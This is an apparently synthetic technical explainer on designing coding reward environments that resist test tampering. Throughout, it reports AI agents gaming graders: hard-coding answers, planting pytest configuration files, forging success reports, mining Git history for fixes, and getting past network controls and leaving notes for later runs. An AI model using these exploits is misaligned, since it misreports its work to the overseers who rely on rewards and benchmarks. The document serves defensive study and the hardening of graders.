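# Designing coding reward environments that resist test tampering

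## How coding models are rewarded, and how tests can be cheated

Language models that write software learn much of the skill by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the successful attempts more likely. The check is usually a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run the submitted code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. The *reward environment* for a task consists of the task itself, the workspace in which the model attempts it, and the *grader*, the program that turns the result into a reward. (Many papers call the grader a verifier.) The grader includes both the tests and the code that runs them, and a fault in either changes what the model learns.

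In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) ran answers to coding-contest problems against predefined test cases. It avoided using a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks because such judges were prone to *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. Tests are prone to it too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code answers to the tests or attack the tests themselves. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. However, that finding is about finished models, and a model still in training becomes more likely to do whatever the grader rewards.

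### One cycle of training

A cycle starts with a task description and a workspace, typically a copy of a software project in an isolated container, where the model can use a command line. The model reads files, runs commands, edits code and eventually submits its work. One complete attempt is called a *rollout*. The Reflection team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the median rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly one in fifty took more than an hour. After the model submits, the grader applies the changes, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

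On its own a 1 or a 0 gives the training algorithm little to go on, since an easy task yields plenty of 1s whatever the model does. The usual answer is to have the model attempt the same task several times and score each attempt against the others. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, run 16 rollouts per task when they train Xiaomi's MiMo models, and compute for each rollout *i* an *advantage*

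A_i = R_i − R̄,

where R_i is the reward of that rollout and R̄ is the average reward of the group. If 4 of the 16 pass, R̄ is 0.25, so each passing rollout gets +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The update then shifts the model's weights so that the text it produced in rollouts with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and the text in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The same number covers everything the model wrote in the rollout. An hour of patient debugging and the shortcut that ended it receive equal credit.

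With this arithmetic, undetected cheating counts most on tasks the model cannot yet solve. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero, and Dong and colleagues drop the group from training. If one attempt passes by undetected cheating, the average reward becomes 1/16 and that attempt gets an advantage of about +0.94, with no honest success in the group to compete with it. DeepSeek-AI's version of the formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, which raises that advantage to almost 3.9, compared with 1 for a pass in a group where half the attempts pass.

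### Turning a bug fix into a task

Training requires a large number of tasks. The Reflection team gathered several million and kept nearly a million for its final run, far too many for people to write by hand. Many software engineering tasks come from the history of open-source projects, using a method that goes back to *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *SWE-bench* is a benchmark for measuring models, but training pipelines have since adopted the method.

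Developers usually submit bug fixes on the code-hosting site GitHub as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and merge. A pull request often includes new tests along with the fix. The environment builder separates the two and restores the project to its state before either was added. At least one of the new tests must fail without the fix and pass with it. The original bug report becomes the task description, the tests go into the grader, and the developers' fix becomes the *reference solution*, which the builder accepts as correct (called the "gold patch" in many papers).

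Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the test files, then discarded any that failed to install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a later benchmark of the same kind, divides the tests for such tasks into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, which is evidence that the fix addresses the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check behaviour that the fix should not change. In SWE-bench, a median of 51 additional tests per task check existing behaviour, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check the requested change.

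Newer pipelines automate this work. The Reflection team uses agents to install an old version of a project, write the grader, and repair both until the before-and-after check succeeds. *Change2Task* (2026) avoids old versions by removing a merged fix from the current code. The target tests must pass before the fix is removed, fail without it, and pass again once it is restored. This method cuts setup time by 58%, and the tasks seem to keep their difficulty, since four coding agents solved 41.1% of both the original and the reconstructed versions.

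All these checks establish that the tests can distinguish the broken program from the developers' version, but a model in training will submit thousands of other programs. The Qwen Team (2026) uses the same fail-then-pass check to train Alibaba's Qwen models, and states in *The Verification Horizon* that this check does not guarantee that the tests match the task description.

### An example: merging intervals

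A function small enough to hold in the head shows how wide that gap can be. A closed interval [a, b], with a no larger than b, stands for every number from a to b, both ends included. The function `merge` takes a list of closed intervals in any order and returns the sorted, disjoint intervals that cover the same points. Given [1, 3] and [2, 6], which overlap, it returns [1, 6]. Given [1, 2] and [2, 3], which share only the point 2, it returns [1, 3]. But [1, 2] and [3, 4] stay as they are, because 2.5 belongs to neither. A correct version takes a few lines of Python:

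```python
def merge(intervals):
    out = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if out and start <= out[-1][1]:
            out[-1][1] = max(out[-1][1], end)
        else:
            out.append([start, end])
    return out
```

The code first sorts the intervals by starting point. If the next interval starts at or before the end of the last one in the output, the code merges the two. Otherwise, it adds the interval to the output as a new entry. The `max` keeps the last interval from being shortened when the new one lies wholly inside it.

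Suppose the grader has three tests, all of which the model can read:

- `[[1,3],[2,6]]` must give `[[1,6]]`
- `[[1,2],[5,7]]` must come back unchanged
- `[]` must give `[]`

The tests look reasonable. One has an overlap, one has a gap, and one covers the empty list, which programmers often forget. Here is how five wrong programs do on them.

| Wrong program | Overlap test | Gap test | Empty test | An input that exposes it |
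|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table: stored answers for the three tested inputs, `[]` for anything else | pass | pass | pass | `[[4,8]]` gives `[]` |
| Always empty: returns `[]` whatever the input | fail | fail | pass | `[[1,3],[2,6]]` gives `[]` |
| No sort: takes the intervals in the order given | pass | pass | pass | `[[5,7],[1,2]]` gives `[[5,7]]` and loses `[1,2]` |
| Shared endpoint missed: joins only if `start < last end` | pass | pass | pass | `[[1,2],[2,3]]` comes back unjoined |
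| End overwritten: uses the new end in place of the larger one | pass | pass | pass | `[[1,10],[2,3]]` gives `[[1,3]]` |

Four of the five earn full reward. The environment would also pass the validation that real repository tasks undergo. If the always-empty program is treated as the project before the fix and the correct version as the project after it, the first two tests fail and then pass, and the third passes both times.

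Real test suites leave similar gaps. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a strong model attack 49 tasks from a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. For more than half of them, the model found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix.

### False positives and false negatives

A *false positive* is a wrong solution that the grader accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct solution that it rejects. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this distinction with two rewards. The proxy reward is 1 when the tests pass, and the true reward is 1 when the program really does the task. Hacking means a proxy reward of 1 with a true reward of 0. The researchers could compute both rewards because they chose an arithmetic puzzle, combining given numbers to reach a target, whose answer a few lines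 of code can check exactly, whereas most software projects offer only the proxy reward.

In the earlier example of 16 attempts at `merge`, four are correct and twelve are wrong. With a perfect grader, the correct ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. If the grader also accepts four of the wrong ones, for example programs that don't sort, the average reward rises to 0.5. Those four go from −0.25 to +0.5, so training now strengthens the mistake it should have weakened. The correct programs drop from +0.75 to +0.5, so the update treats them the same as the unsorted ones.

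False negatives, where tests reject correct solutions, get less attention, though they may be as common. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard benchmark tasks rejected correct solutions. The causes can be trivial. The Qwen Team shows a task whose entire description is "Code to delete a dataset" and whose test requires an output message containing the original developer's typo, so a program that spells the message correctly fails. In `merge`, a test that requires lists would wrongly reject a program that returns the right intervals as tuples if the task never said which to use.

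A false negative wastes a good attempt and can leave cheating as the only way to earn the reward. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems along with an editable test file. In nine of the problems the tests were at fault, because they accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded test answers on four of those nine and on one of the remaining 145. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Nine problems is a small sample and these are older models, but the difference is large, and it suggests that removing unfair tests also removes a reason to cheat.

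### Tampering, overfitting and answer retrieval

The Qwen Team would call the unsorted `merge` an ordinary false positive, since it keeps "reward hacking" for an agent that actively exploits a weakness. Khalifa and colleagues look only at the outcome. Their test is more useful to someone building a grader, because a cheat and an honest mistake earn the same reward, and intent is hard to establish from a finished program. The builder does need to know what the grader wrongly relied on, since that determines the repair.

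*Test tampering* means earning the reward by altering or influencing the grading process. It is possible when the grader relies on something the agent can change. The test file is the obvious example, but the Qwen Team's catalogue of suspect behaviours also covers stored expected outputs, test configuration, the versions of supporting libraries, time limits, and the selection of which tests to run. In the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, one model overrode the checking function and another changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Other graders rely on what the submitted program reports about itself. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns about graders that treat printed output as evidence of correctness, and *Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) lists exiting early with a success status among the known hacks. The remedy is to run the grading separately from the agent,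 with clean copies of everything it relies on, and without using the submitted program's own report of success.

A model can change or delete a test without trying to cheat. In six EvilGenie runs, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script after writing a correct solution, apparently to tidy up. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a small coding agent, counts adding a "skip this test" marker to an existing test as a hack, but allows that some changes to tests are legitimate additions or adaptations.

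In *test overfitting*, a program fits the tests without doing the task. It leaves the grader untouched and exploits the assumption that code which handles the tested inputs will handle the rest. The simplest form is a lookup table. Rajan found more elaborate ones among the successful attempts used to train an open coding agent, including a patch that recognises the test's random seeds from the state of the random-number generator and then answers from a table. Gabor and colleagues describe less clear-cut cases, in which programs solve small inputs by brute force and return a fixed answer for large ones, and they decline to call these outright hacking. Separation does not prevent any of this. Addressing it requires a sound criterion of correctness, tests that follow from the specification and run on fresh inputs, tests the agent cannot read, and some measure of how many wrong programs still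 pass. The same measures catch the three buggy versions of `merge`, which could have been written in good faith.

With *answer retrieval*, the agent finds the solution instead of working it out. The program it submits may be correct, in which case it is not a false positive in the sense above, and even the strongest test won't reject it. Grading by tests assumes that an agent that submits a working fix was able to produce it, and retrieval breaks that assumption. Builders often make retrieval possible themselves. Gui explains that they copy a project with its full history and reset it to an earlier date, and a careless reset leaves the later history, including the developers' fix, in the workspace.

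Gui pruned the repository history and blocked the network on 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, so that models could not look up the answers. Nearly every model still tried to, mostly on the hardest tasks. He thinks the models picked up this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but records of finished models cannot show where the habit came from.

The Qwen Team's figures suggest why such a habit would form. In an environment with much of the leakage already removed, rollouts that tampered with the grading machinery passed 41.47% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all rollouts. Rollouts that retrieved a ready-made solution made up 4.32% of the total but passed 72.34% of the time. These are correlations, and fixes may be easier to find for some tasks than others. Still, when separating the agent from the grader, the builder has to remove answers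 from the workspace and block network access, and then monitor what the agent looks up during training.

The builder first separates the agent from the grader, because even the best test suite is worthless if the agent can edit it. Next, the builder specifies what makes an output correct, which is easy for `merge` but hard for many real tasks, and uses that specification to derive tests to run on fresh inputs. For a few tasks, a formal specification and a proof can replace tests. Some of the tests must stay hidden from the agent. The builder then plants bugs in correct programs to see how many the suite catches, has an attacker try to cheat the whole environment, and fixes the weaknesses the attacker finds. Training begins only after these steps, and the builder has to keep watching for new hacks. The Reflection team, for example, rewrote its instructions for spotting hacks during the run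 as the model discovered new ones.

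## Separating the agent from the grader

To grade a coding task, the grader usually has to run code that the agent wrote. That code can change anything it can access while it runs, so the agent keeps some influence over its grade after it has stopped working. For example, a simple grader for a `merge` function might start a test runner in the agent's container. The runner imports the agent's file, calls the function on three inputs and prints a report, which the grader reads. Even if all three expected answers are right, the reward also depends on the runner, its settings, the Python interpreter and the report, and the agent controlled the whole container just before grading.

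Security engineers use the term *trust boundary* for the line between what an attacker can influence and what a system accepts without checking. In a reward environment, this line should separate the agent, its workspace and everything it submits from the code that decides the reward. The builder begins by listing everything that crosses the line.

### What a grader relies on

Most builders restore the test files before grading, but other files can affect the results just as much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an example in SWE-bench in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. The benchmark's grader resets the test files that the developers changed but keeps any new file the agent added. The test runner, pytest, automatically loads a configuration file with the right name, so an agent can add a nine-line file that changes how pytest reports results and turns nearly every failure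 into a pass.

Tools and libraries are open to the same problem. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. An agent replaces the download program, the grader later uses that program to fetch its test runner, and the runner that arrives reports success whatever happens. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collects hints from public reports, and these hints also cover the shell, the package installer, the language interpreter, and background processes that wait for grading to start. The safeguards in *sudo L7* (2026) also cover the settings of Git, which records a project's history, because those settings can hide an edit from the step that collects the agent's changes.

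The submitted program can also fake its results. It often runs in the same process as the tests, so it can end that process early with a success code or print the lines that a passing run would print. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), an executable check passes only if a particular completion line appears, which a program that exits early never reaches. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) sets the reward to zero if the build fails, if grading exceeds its time limit, or if fewer tests run than the grader declared. These rules catch missing results. To guard against a forged report that looks complete, the comparison that decides whether a test passes has to happen somewhere the program can't reach.

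Tasks that reward speed also depend on a clock. In KernelBench, the agent writes faster programs for graphics processors, and Zeng and colleagues moved the timing into a separate process. On one task, their attacker then returned correct results during the correctness check but zeros, which take little time to produce, during the timed runs. When the grader began to check every timed run, the attacker computed the answer once and returned the stored copy, since the input never changed. Using a new input for each run fixed this.

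One test can also affect the next. Houlamy and colleagues found a Terminal-Bench task whose tests run a program first as Python and then as compiled C in the same environment. When run as Python, the program can overwrite the compiled version with one that prints the expected answer.

### Grading in a fresh sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment, usually a container, that limits what the code inside can touch. The following procedure combines the safeguards in these systems:

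1. Stop the agent and every process it started.
2. Copy out only the files that the task names as outputs, without executing anything in the workspace.
3. Start a new sandbox from the task's original image and put the outputs in it. Then lay the grader's own tests and configuration on top, so that they replace any file of the same name.
4. Rebuild compiled programs from source.
5. Run the code without network access, as a user who can neither read the expected answers nor write the reward.
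6. Compare the outputs with the expected answers outside the sandbox, and record the reward there.

Choosing which files to transfer to the grader is easy to get wrong, and Zeng and colleagues call the list of transferred files "part of the defense". In one of their tasks, a bug fix in the astronomy library Astropy, they had moved grading to a fresh container but copied the agent's whole working directory into it, so the agent's own test files replaced the real checks. Their first repair was to transfer only the file that held the fix and have the grader supply the tests.

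A patch can cause the same problem as a directory. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, grades in a separate environment but applies the agent's patch there first, so any file the patch adds is present when the tests run. *Sandman* (2026) describes a sandbox service for training that leaves test-configuration files out of the patch because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. When the task allows it, the grader can accept very few files from the agent. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of formal mathematics, the grader takes two named paths from the agent and everything else from a trusted copy.

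The last step removes the grader's reliance on reports. SplitBench, a framework by Houlamy and colleagues, splits each test in two. For `merge`, the grader would send the input `[[1,3],[2,6]]` into the sandbox, where a small program would call the agent's function and return the result. The grader would then compare that result with `[[1,6]]` outside the sandbox. It ignores any message that all tests passed. Code in the sandbox could take over the program that returns the values, but it would still have to return `[[1,6]]` to pass. Each test or group of tests gets its own copy of the sandbox, which also stops the Python and C halves from interfering with each other.

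Anything the submission returns to the grader is still untrusted input. SplitBench accepts only one value, in a fixed format and below a fixed size. While converting tasks, its reviewers found a grader that reserved memory based on a number the submission reported, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory.

Some builders instead try to detect tampering by inspecting the agent's sandbox. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains groups of agents that share full control of one sandbox, explains that this is circular because the agent may have replaced the tools used to list or fingerprint the files. It therefore keeps its reference answers on a server outside the sandbox.

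The grader also needs a rule for errors. If a broken sandbox cancels the grade, an agent that expects to fail can break the sandbox and, in training, avoid the negative advantage that a failure would have brought. SplitBench counts a crash, timeout or malformed result inside the sandbox as a failure, and treats an attempt as invalid only if the infrastructure outside the sandbox is at fault.

When the expected answers must enter the sandbox, file permissions protect them less well than keeping them outside would. In *RSI-Forge* (2026), the grader loads the test data into memory and deletes the copy on disk before the submitted code runs. Its developers acknowledge that other grading materials remained accessible in some environments.

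### Keeping the answer out of reach

Even a perfectly separated grader does not stop an agent from looking up the answer, and in repository tasks the most likely place to find a fix is the Git history. Git stores each saved version of a project, called a commit, as an object, and a branch is only a pointer to one commit. Resetting a project to an earlier date moves the pointer but leaves the later commits in storage until a clean-up deletes them. By default, the clean-up keeps recent objects and anything in Git's log of past pointer positions. The builder therefore has to remove the later branches and tags, clear that log and force the deletion. Starting a new repository from the bare files is simpler, but it also removes history that an honest engineer would consult.

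The leak has distorted published scores. According to Wang and colleagues, IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the commit history.

Gui, whose 20 tasks had no answer left to find, ran nine models three times on each, 540 runs in all, in a sandbox where they could read the code but not change it. He sorted their searches into three levels:

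- *Future mining*, the mildest, means using ordinary Git commands to look for commits later than the starting point, or trying to fetch the fix from the project's website.
- *Hidden recovery* means reading Git's raw storage for commits that no branch points to.
- An *out-of-repository scan* covers the rest of the disk, in search of a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests.

He did not count a routine look at the full history, or a fix that the model remembered from its training data.

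At least one model searched this way in 18 of the 20 tasks, but the models differed a lot. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash searched in nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code searched in one of the ten, and it only queried installed packages, which Gui considers normal work for a task about a broken build. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same on that task and didn't search in any of the other 19. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an old commit and that the fix might still be there. It checked the branches, the raw storage, the network and the disk, found nothing, and went back to the task.

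These counts probably overstate cheating somewhat, because the third level includes listing system libraries, which an engineer might do for innocent reasons. Gui also chose tasks at the edge of what models can solve, and tested no GPT models. But training tends to use tasks of that difficulty, so a builder should expect an agent to look everywhere.

Answers can also leak from outside the version history. The Reflection team's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes tasks made by deleting a feature from a working project and asking the model to write it again. Compiled files can preserve the deleted code, so the team rebuilt those files from the reduced source, scanned the images for surviving copies, and had agents try to recover what was left. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes a log-analysis task with a file of precomputed answers in a neighbouring directory. OpenAI's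 o3 found the file and copied the answers in two steps, while doing the task as intended takes about eight.

Network access should be off unless the task needs it, and then open only to named destinations. Even these can expose more than the builder intended. For example, an agent that can install packages may install a newer version of the project that already contains the fix. Houlamy and colleagues recount how agents in OpenAI's internal security evaluations got past network controls in July 2026 through flaws in a package mirror they had permission to use. Earlier agents had used the mirror's shared credentials to leave notes for later runs. The connection to the model's provider can also give an agent outside access, since it may offer web search and file storage. SplitBench forwards only the requests that generate text.

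### Ten benchmarks under attack

Wang and colleagues measured how often builders make these mistakes. Their auditing agent, BenchJack, first maps how a benchmark grades, then searches the code for known kinds of flaw, and finally writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. BenchJack earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task, and scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench.

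The audit found 219 distinct flaws in eight classes. The table gives one example from each class, with a fix from Wang and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers.

| Flaw class | Example | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's patch and the tests in one container | Run the grader outside the agent's environment and copy the outputs to it |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena's public repository holds 5,000 questions with their answers | Keep answers and grading criteria out of the agent's reach |
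| Remote code execution in the grader | AgentBench's grader runs the text of an answer as Python | Parse answers strictly as data and check their format |
| Prompt injection of a model judge | WebArena pastes the answer into the judge's instructions without marking it off | Mark off the agent's text, demand a structured verdict, and cross-check it with fixed rules |
| Weak string matching | In WebArena, one long list of numbers and words matches many short answers | Require exact or near-exact matches, and test the matcher on wrong answers |
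| Gaps in evaluation logic | In MLE-bench, a crash in the scoring code does not count as a failure | Submit an empty answer to every task and investigate any score above zero |
| Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE reads the reward from a file that the agent could have written | Recompute the result outside the agent's environment |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gives a container full privileges and control over the host's other containers | Grant only what the task requires |

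Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. A single benchmark-wide flaw is enough for a near-perfect score, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage. Isolation failures and reliance on untrusted output did the most harm, because an agent can exploit them without understanding the individual task.

Patching worked only on benchmarks whose design was already sound. After one round of patches, the original exploits almost always failed. But when BenchJack attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which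 means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. These figures measure the opportunity for cheating, since BenchJack was instructed to cheat. A model in training has no such instructions, but it gets thousands of attempts and a reward for each success.

### What hardening achieves

Thaman's experiment comes closer to ordinary behaviour. He gave 13 models multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis, performance work and file reconstruction, without mentioning grading or cheating. His baseline environment followed common practice by keeping grading scripts and metadata near the agent's working files. The hardened version added four measures, which he also tested individually.

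| Environment | Share of runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Only the necessary files visible | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Honest work did not suffer, as success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance. No single measure removed half of the exploits, so moving the grader alone leaves most of them in place. Some of the improvement follows from the definition, because Thaman counts reading the grader's metadata as an exploit, and an agent cannot read a file that is no longer there. The models he tested are about a year old or older, and he expects stronger ones to find subtler exploits.

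The Reflection team reports using similar measures for training at scale. It evaluated each patch in a separate environment and removed later history from the project images. It also ran every software task through the same submission and grading path that training would use, since a task that works on the builder's machine can fail under the real isolation and resource limits. For command-line tasks, a script containing the reference solution had to earn full reward in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five. In the team's automatically generated command-line tasks, the agent and grader at first shared one environment, but the team separated them because this setup proved too easy to hack.

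In addition to this separation, a model judge read every software submission that passed the tests, and those it classified as hacks received no reward.

### What separation costs

Each restriction can cause a correct solution to fail. Zeng and colleagues narrowed the list of transferred files for a task that asks for a command-line image classifier, and all 11 known solutions still passed. A model then wrote a new, correct solution in which a launcher called a second file. It failed because the second file was not on the list and so was not transferred. The list has to allow for solutions that nobody has written yet, so testing it on the reference solution is not enough.

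Tests may also depend on the state of the workspace, such as a package the agent installed, a server it left running, or a file's permissions. Houlamy and colleagues give the best measure of how common this is. They used coding agents to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to their framework, and 180 worked, at a median cost of about $10. Of the 22 that did not, 14 were incompatible with the design: five needed special privileges or system paths, four set a speed target, three required a running process, and two put their results where the framework could not collect them. The other eight had different problems, such as a reference solution that failed its own tests. The design also rules out tasks whose tests need the network during grading.

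On the tasks that did convert, the old and new graders agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. Several of the disagreements were mistakes by the old grader, which had counted crashed tests as passes. Most DeepSWE tasks also come with regression tests, sometimes thousands, which check that existing features still work. Rewriting all of these would have been impractical, so 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks still accept the test runner's own report for them. An agent that forged this report could hide damage to existing features, but could not use it to pass the tests for the new feature.

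Small differences between the two sandboxes can also change a grade. Before grading, Sandman's service checks whether the network access, processor and memory limits, user identity, time limit, hash seed and time zone match the values declared in the task. Without this check, a correct program might fail only because the grading sandbox has less memory.

### Wrong programs in a secure grader

Separation limits what the submitted code can reach, but the code still runs during grading, and separation does not make it correct. Houlamy and colleagues tested the remaining risk by giving Claude Opus 5.5 everything about the grading except the hidden answers and asking it to pass without solving the tasks. Of its 168 completed attempts, 42 succeeded. None used a flaw in the framework, although the model was told not to try to escape its container.

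Of those 42 passes, 33 exploited weak tests. One task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, and its test passes any answer file that contains the right number, so the attacker submitted a file listing every number below ten million. Five other passes relied on answers that were already public, and one on an answer that the converting agent had left in a comment. In the remaining three, the submitted code took over the program that called it and supplied the expected values by other means. One of these tasks asked for new statistical functions in a data library, and the submission passed the calls to a different library that already had them.

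Zeng and colleagues also found that attackers who could read the grader's code still succeeded in most attempts when separation was the only defense. The unsorted `merge` passes the same three tests in a fresh sandbox without any attack.

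## Choosing what decides whether an output is correct

A sandbox can protect the grader's expected answers, but someone still has to work them out. For `merge`, anyone can do that on paper. For a program that forecasts river levels, nobody may know the right output for a given input, or finding it may take more work than writing the program did. In software testing, a *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a program's output for a given input is correct. William Howden introduced the term in 1978, and researchers now call the difficulty of finding a good oracle the *oracle problem*.

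Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* dealt with the hardest cases, including programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Weyuker also noticed that a tester can often tell a result is wrong without knowing the right one. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of a cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong. This check is only a partial oracle, since a program that always returns 0.5 would pass it.

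Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field, define two kinds of reliability for an oracle. They compare the oracle D with an imaginary ground truth G that always gives the right verdict on an observed behaviour *a*:

- D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct.
- D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything correct.

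An unsound oracle accepts some wrong outputs (false positives), and an incomplete one rejects some correct outputs (false negatives). Soundness and completeness are each easy to get alone, since a grader that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Oracles cannot in general have both, so the builder has to decide which errors matter more. Neither property helps with inputs that the grader never tries. Four wrong programs passed the example tests for `merge`, even though all three expected outputs were correct.

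### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the knowledge of correct behaviour comes from: a specification, something else the project already has, general facts about programs, or a person.

A *specified* oracle checks the output against a formal statement of what the program should do. For `merge`, the output intervals must be in order, must not share any point, and must cover the same points as the input. The grader can check these conditions without computing the right answer. It checks the first two in one pass through the list. For the third, it collects every endpoint in the input and the output, adds the midpoint between each neighbouring pair, and checks that each point lies in an input interval exactly when it lies in an output interval. These points are enough because coverage can change only at an endpoint.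 The unsorted `merge` turns [5, 7] and [1, 2] into [5, 7] alone, so it fails at the point 1.

Most projects have no such specification, and writing one takes skill. Specifications also tend to describe a simplified version of the program, so the builder may need extra code to translate real outputs into the specification's terms. The oracle misses any error that the specification doesn't rule out. Without the rule about order, for instance, a program could return the right intervals backwards and still pass. Specified oracles work best when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as in scheduling or route planning. They also suit tasks with many correct answers, because one rule can accept them all.

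A *derived* oracle gets its verdict from something that already exists, such as an earlier version of the program, a second implementation, the documentation or a record of past runs. (Barr and colleagues also include metamorphic relations, which compare a program's outputs on related inputs.) To test a faster `merge`, the builder can run the slow one on the same lists and compare the results. This takes little work, but the grader inherits every mistake in its source, and those mistakes can be hard to spot. The tool Daikon, for example, infers rules that seem to hold when a program runs. In one study the survey cites, people who filtered Daikon's rules misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

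Pass-to-pass tests are derived oracles too, because they assume that the old version was right about everything the task does not mention. That assumption works for most bug fixes but fails when the requirement has changed. If an older `merge` kept [1, 2] and [2, 3] apart and the task is to join them, every correct solution will fail a leftover test of the old behaviour. Derived oracles are most useful when behaviour should stay the same while the code changes, as in optimisation, translation to another language, or restructuring.

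An *implicit* oracle checks for failures that are wrong in almost any program, such as crashes, deadlocks and memory leaks. These checks don't depend on the task, so a tester can run a program on millions of random inputs and see whether any of them makes it fail. However, they miss nearly all errors specific to the task. None of the five wrong versions of `merge` crashes or hangs, so all of them would pass, even the one that always returns an empty list. If an implicit oracle were the only source of reward, it would therefore teach a model to write programs that avoid crashing but don't do the task. It is a good addition to other checks when the task concerns memory safety, concurrency or the handling of malformed files. Even then, the builder should make sure that a crash is a failure, since some programs are supposed to stop on bad input.

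The last resort is a *human* oracle, a person who looks at the output and decides whether it is correct. People are slow and expensive, so research in this area mostly tries to give them fewer, more readable cases. One study in the survey found that people judged test strings faster and more accurately when the strings resembled real language. In reinforcement learning nobody can read every rollout, so people have to put their judgement into the grader beforehand as expected outputs, as in the three tests for `merge`. *The Verification Horizon* describes expert review as faithful to what the user wants and hard to game, but impossible to scale. It adds that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample reveals an omission. People are therefore most useful for settling what an ambiguous task means and for checking a sample of the grader's verdicts.

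### Using the reference solution as an oracle

A task built from a bug fix comes with a reference solution, which is an obvious choice for a derived oracle. The grader runs the submission and the reference on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Nobody has to write expected answers, so any valid input can become a test. Each program needs its own copy of the input. Otherwise, a submission could empty the input list and return `[]`, and the reference, run next on the emptied list, would return `[]` too.

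Rajan measured how often a disagreement with the reference means that the submission is wrong, using patches from the training data of an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Every patch had passed its task's tests, which is why the agent's developers had kept it. For each task, a model read the issue, the reference and the patch, then wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of them the issue described. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference, dropped any input that gave two different results, and then ran it on the patch.

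| Result of the comparison | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

A grader that required identical behaviour on every input would have rejected 530 patches to catch those 60. Of the 169 patches that differed on a described input, the model reviewer judged 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Most of the harmless differences came from ordering, formatting or random draws, and in 15 of the harmless cases the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. The reviewer did not examine patches that differed only on other inputs, so some of those may also be wrong.

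The type of task also matters. In most of that dataset's tasks, the model has to reverse a small planted bug, which leaves little room for variation. The references in R2E-Gym are real commits that often add features. There, 59% of 485 patches differed from the reference only on inputs outside the issue, compared with 41% in the first dataset. The share of wrong fixes was slightly lower, at 5.4%.

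A disagreement is therefore a reason to look at the task description again, and the right response depends on what the description requires:

- If it does not settle the output for that input, the builder should drop the input or make the task more precise.
- If it allows several outputs, the grader needs a rule that accepts all of them in place of a test for equality.
- If it settles the output and the reference is wrong, the reference needs fixing.
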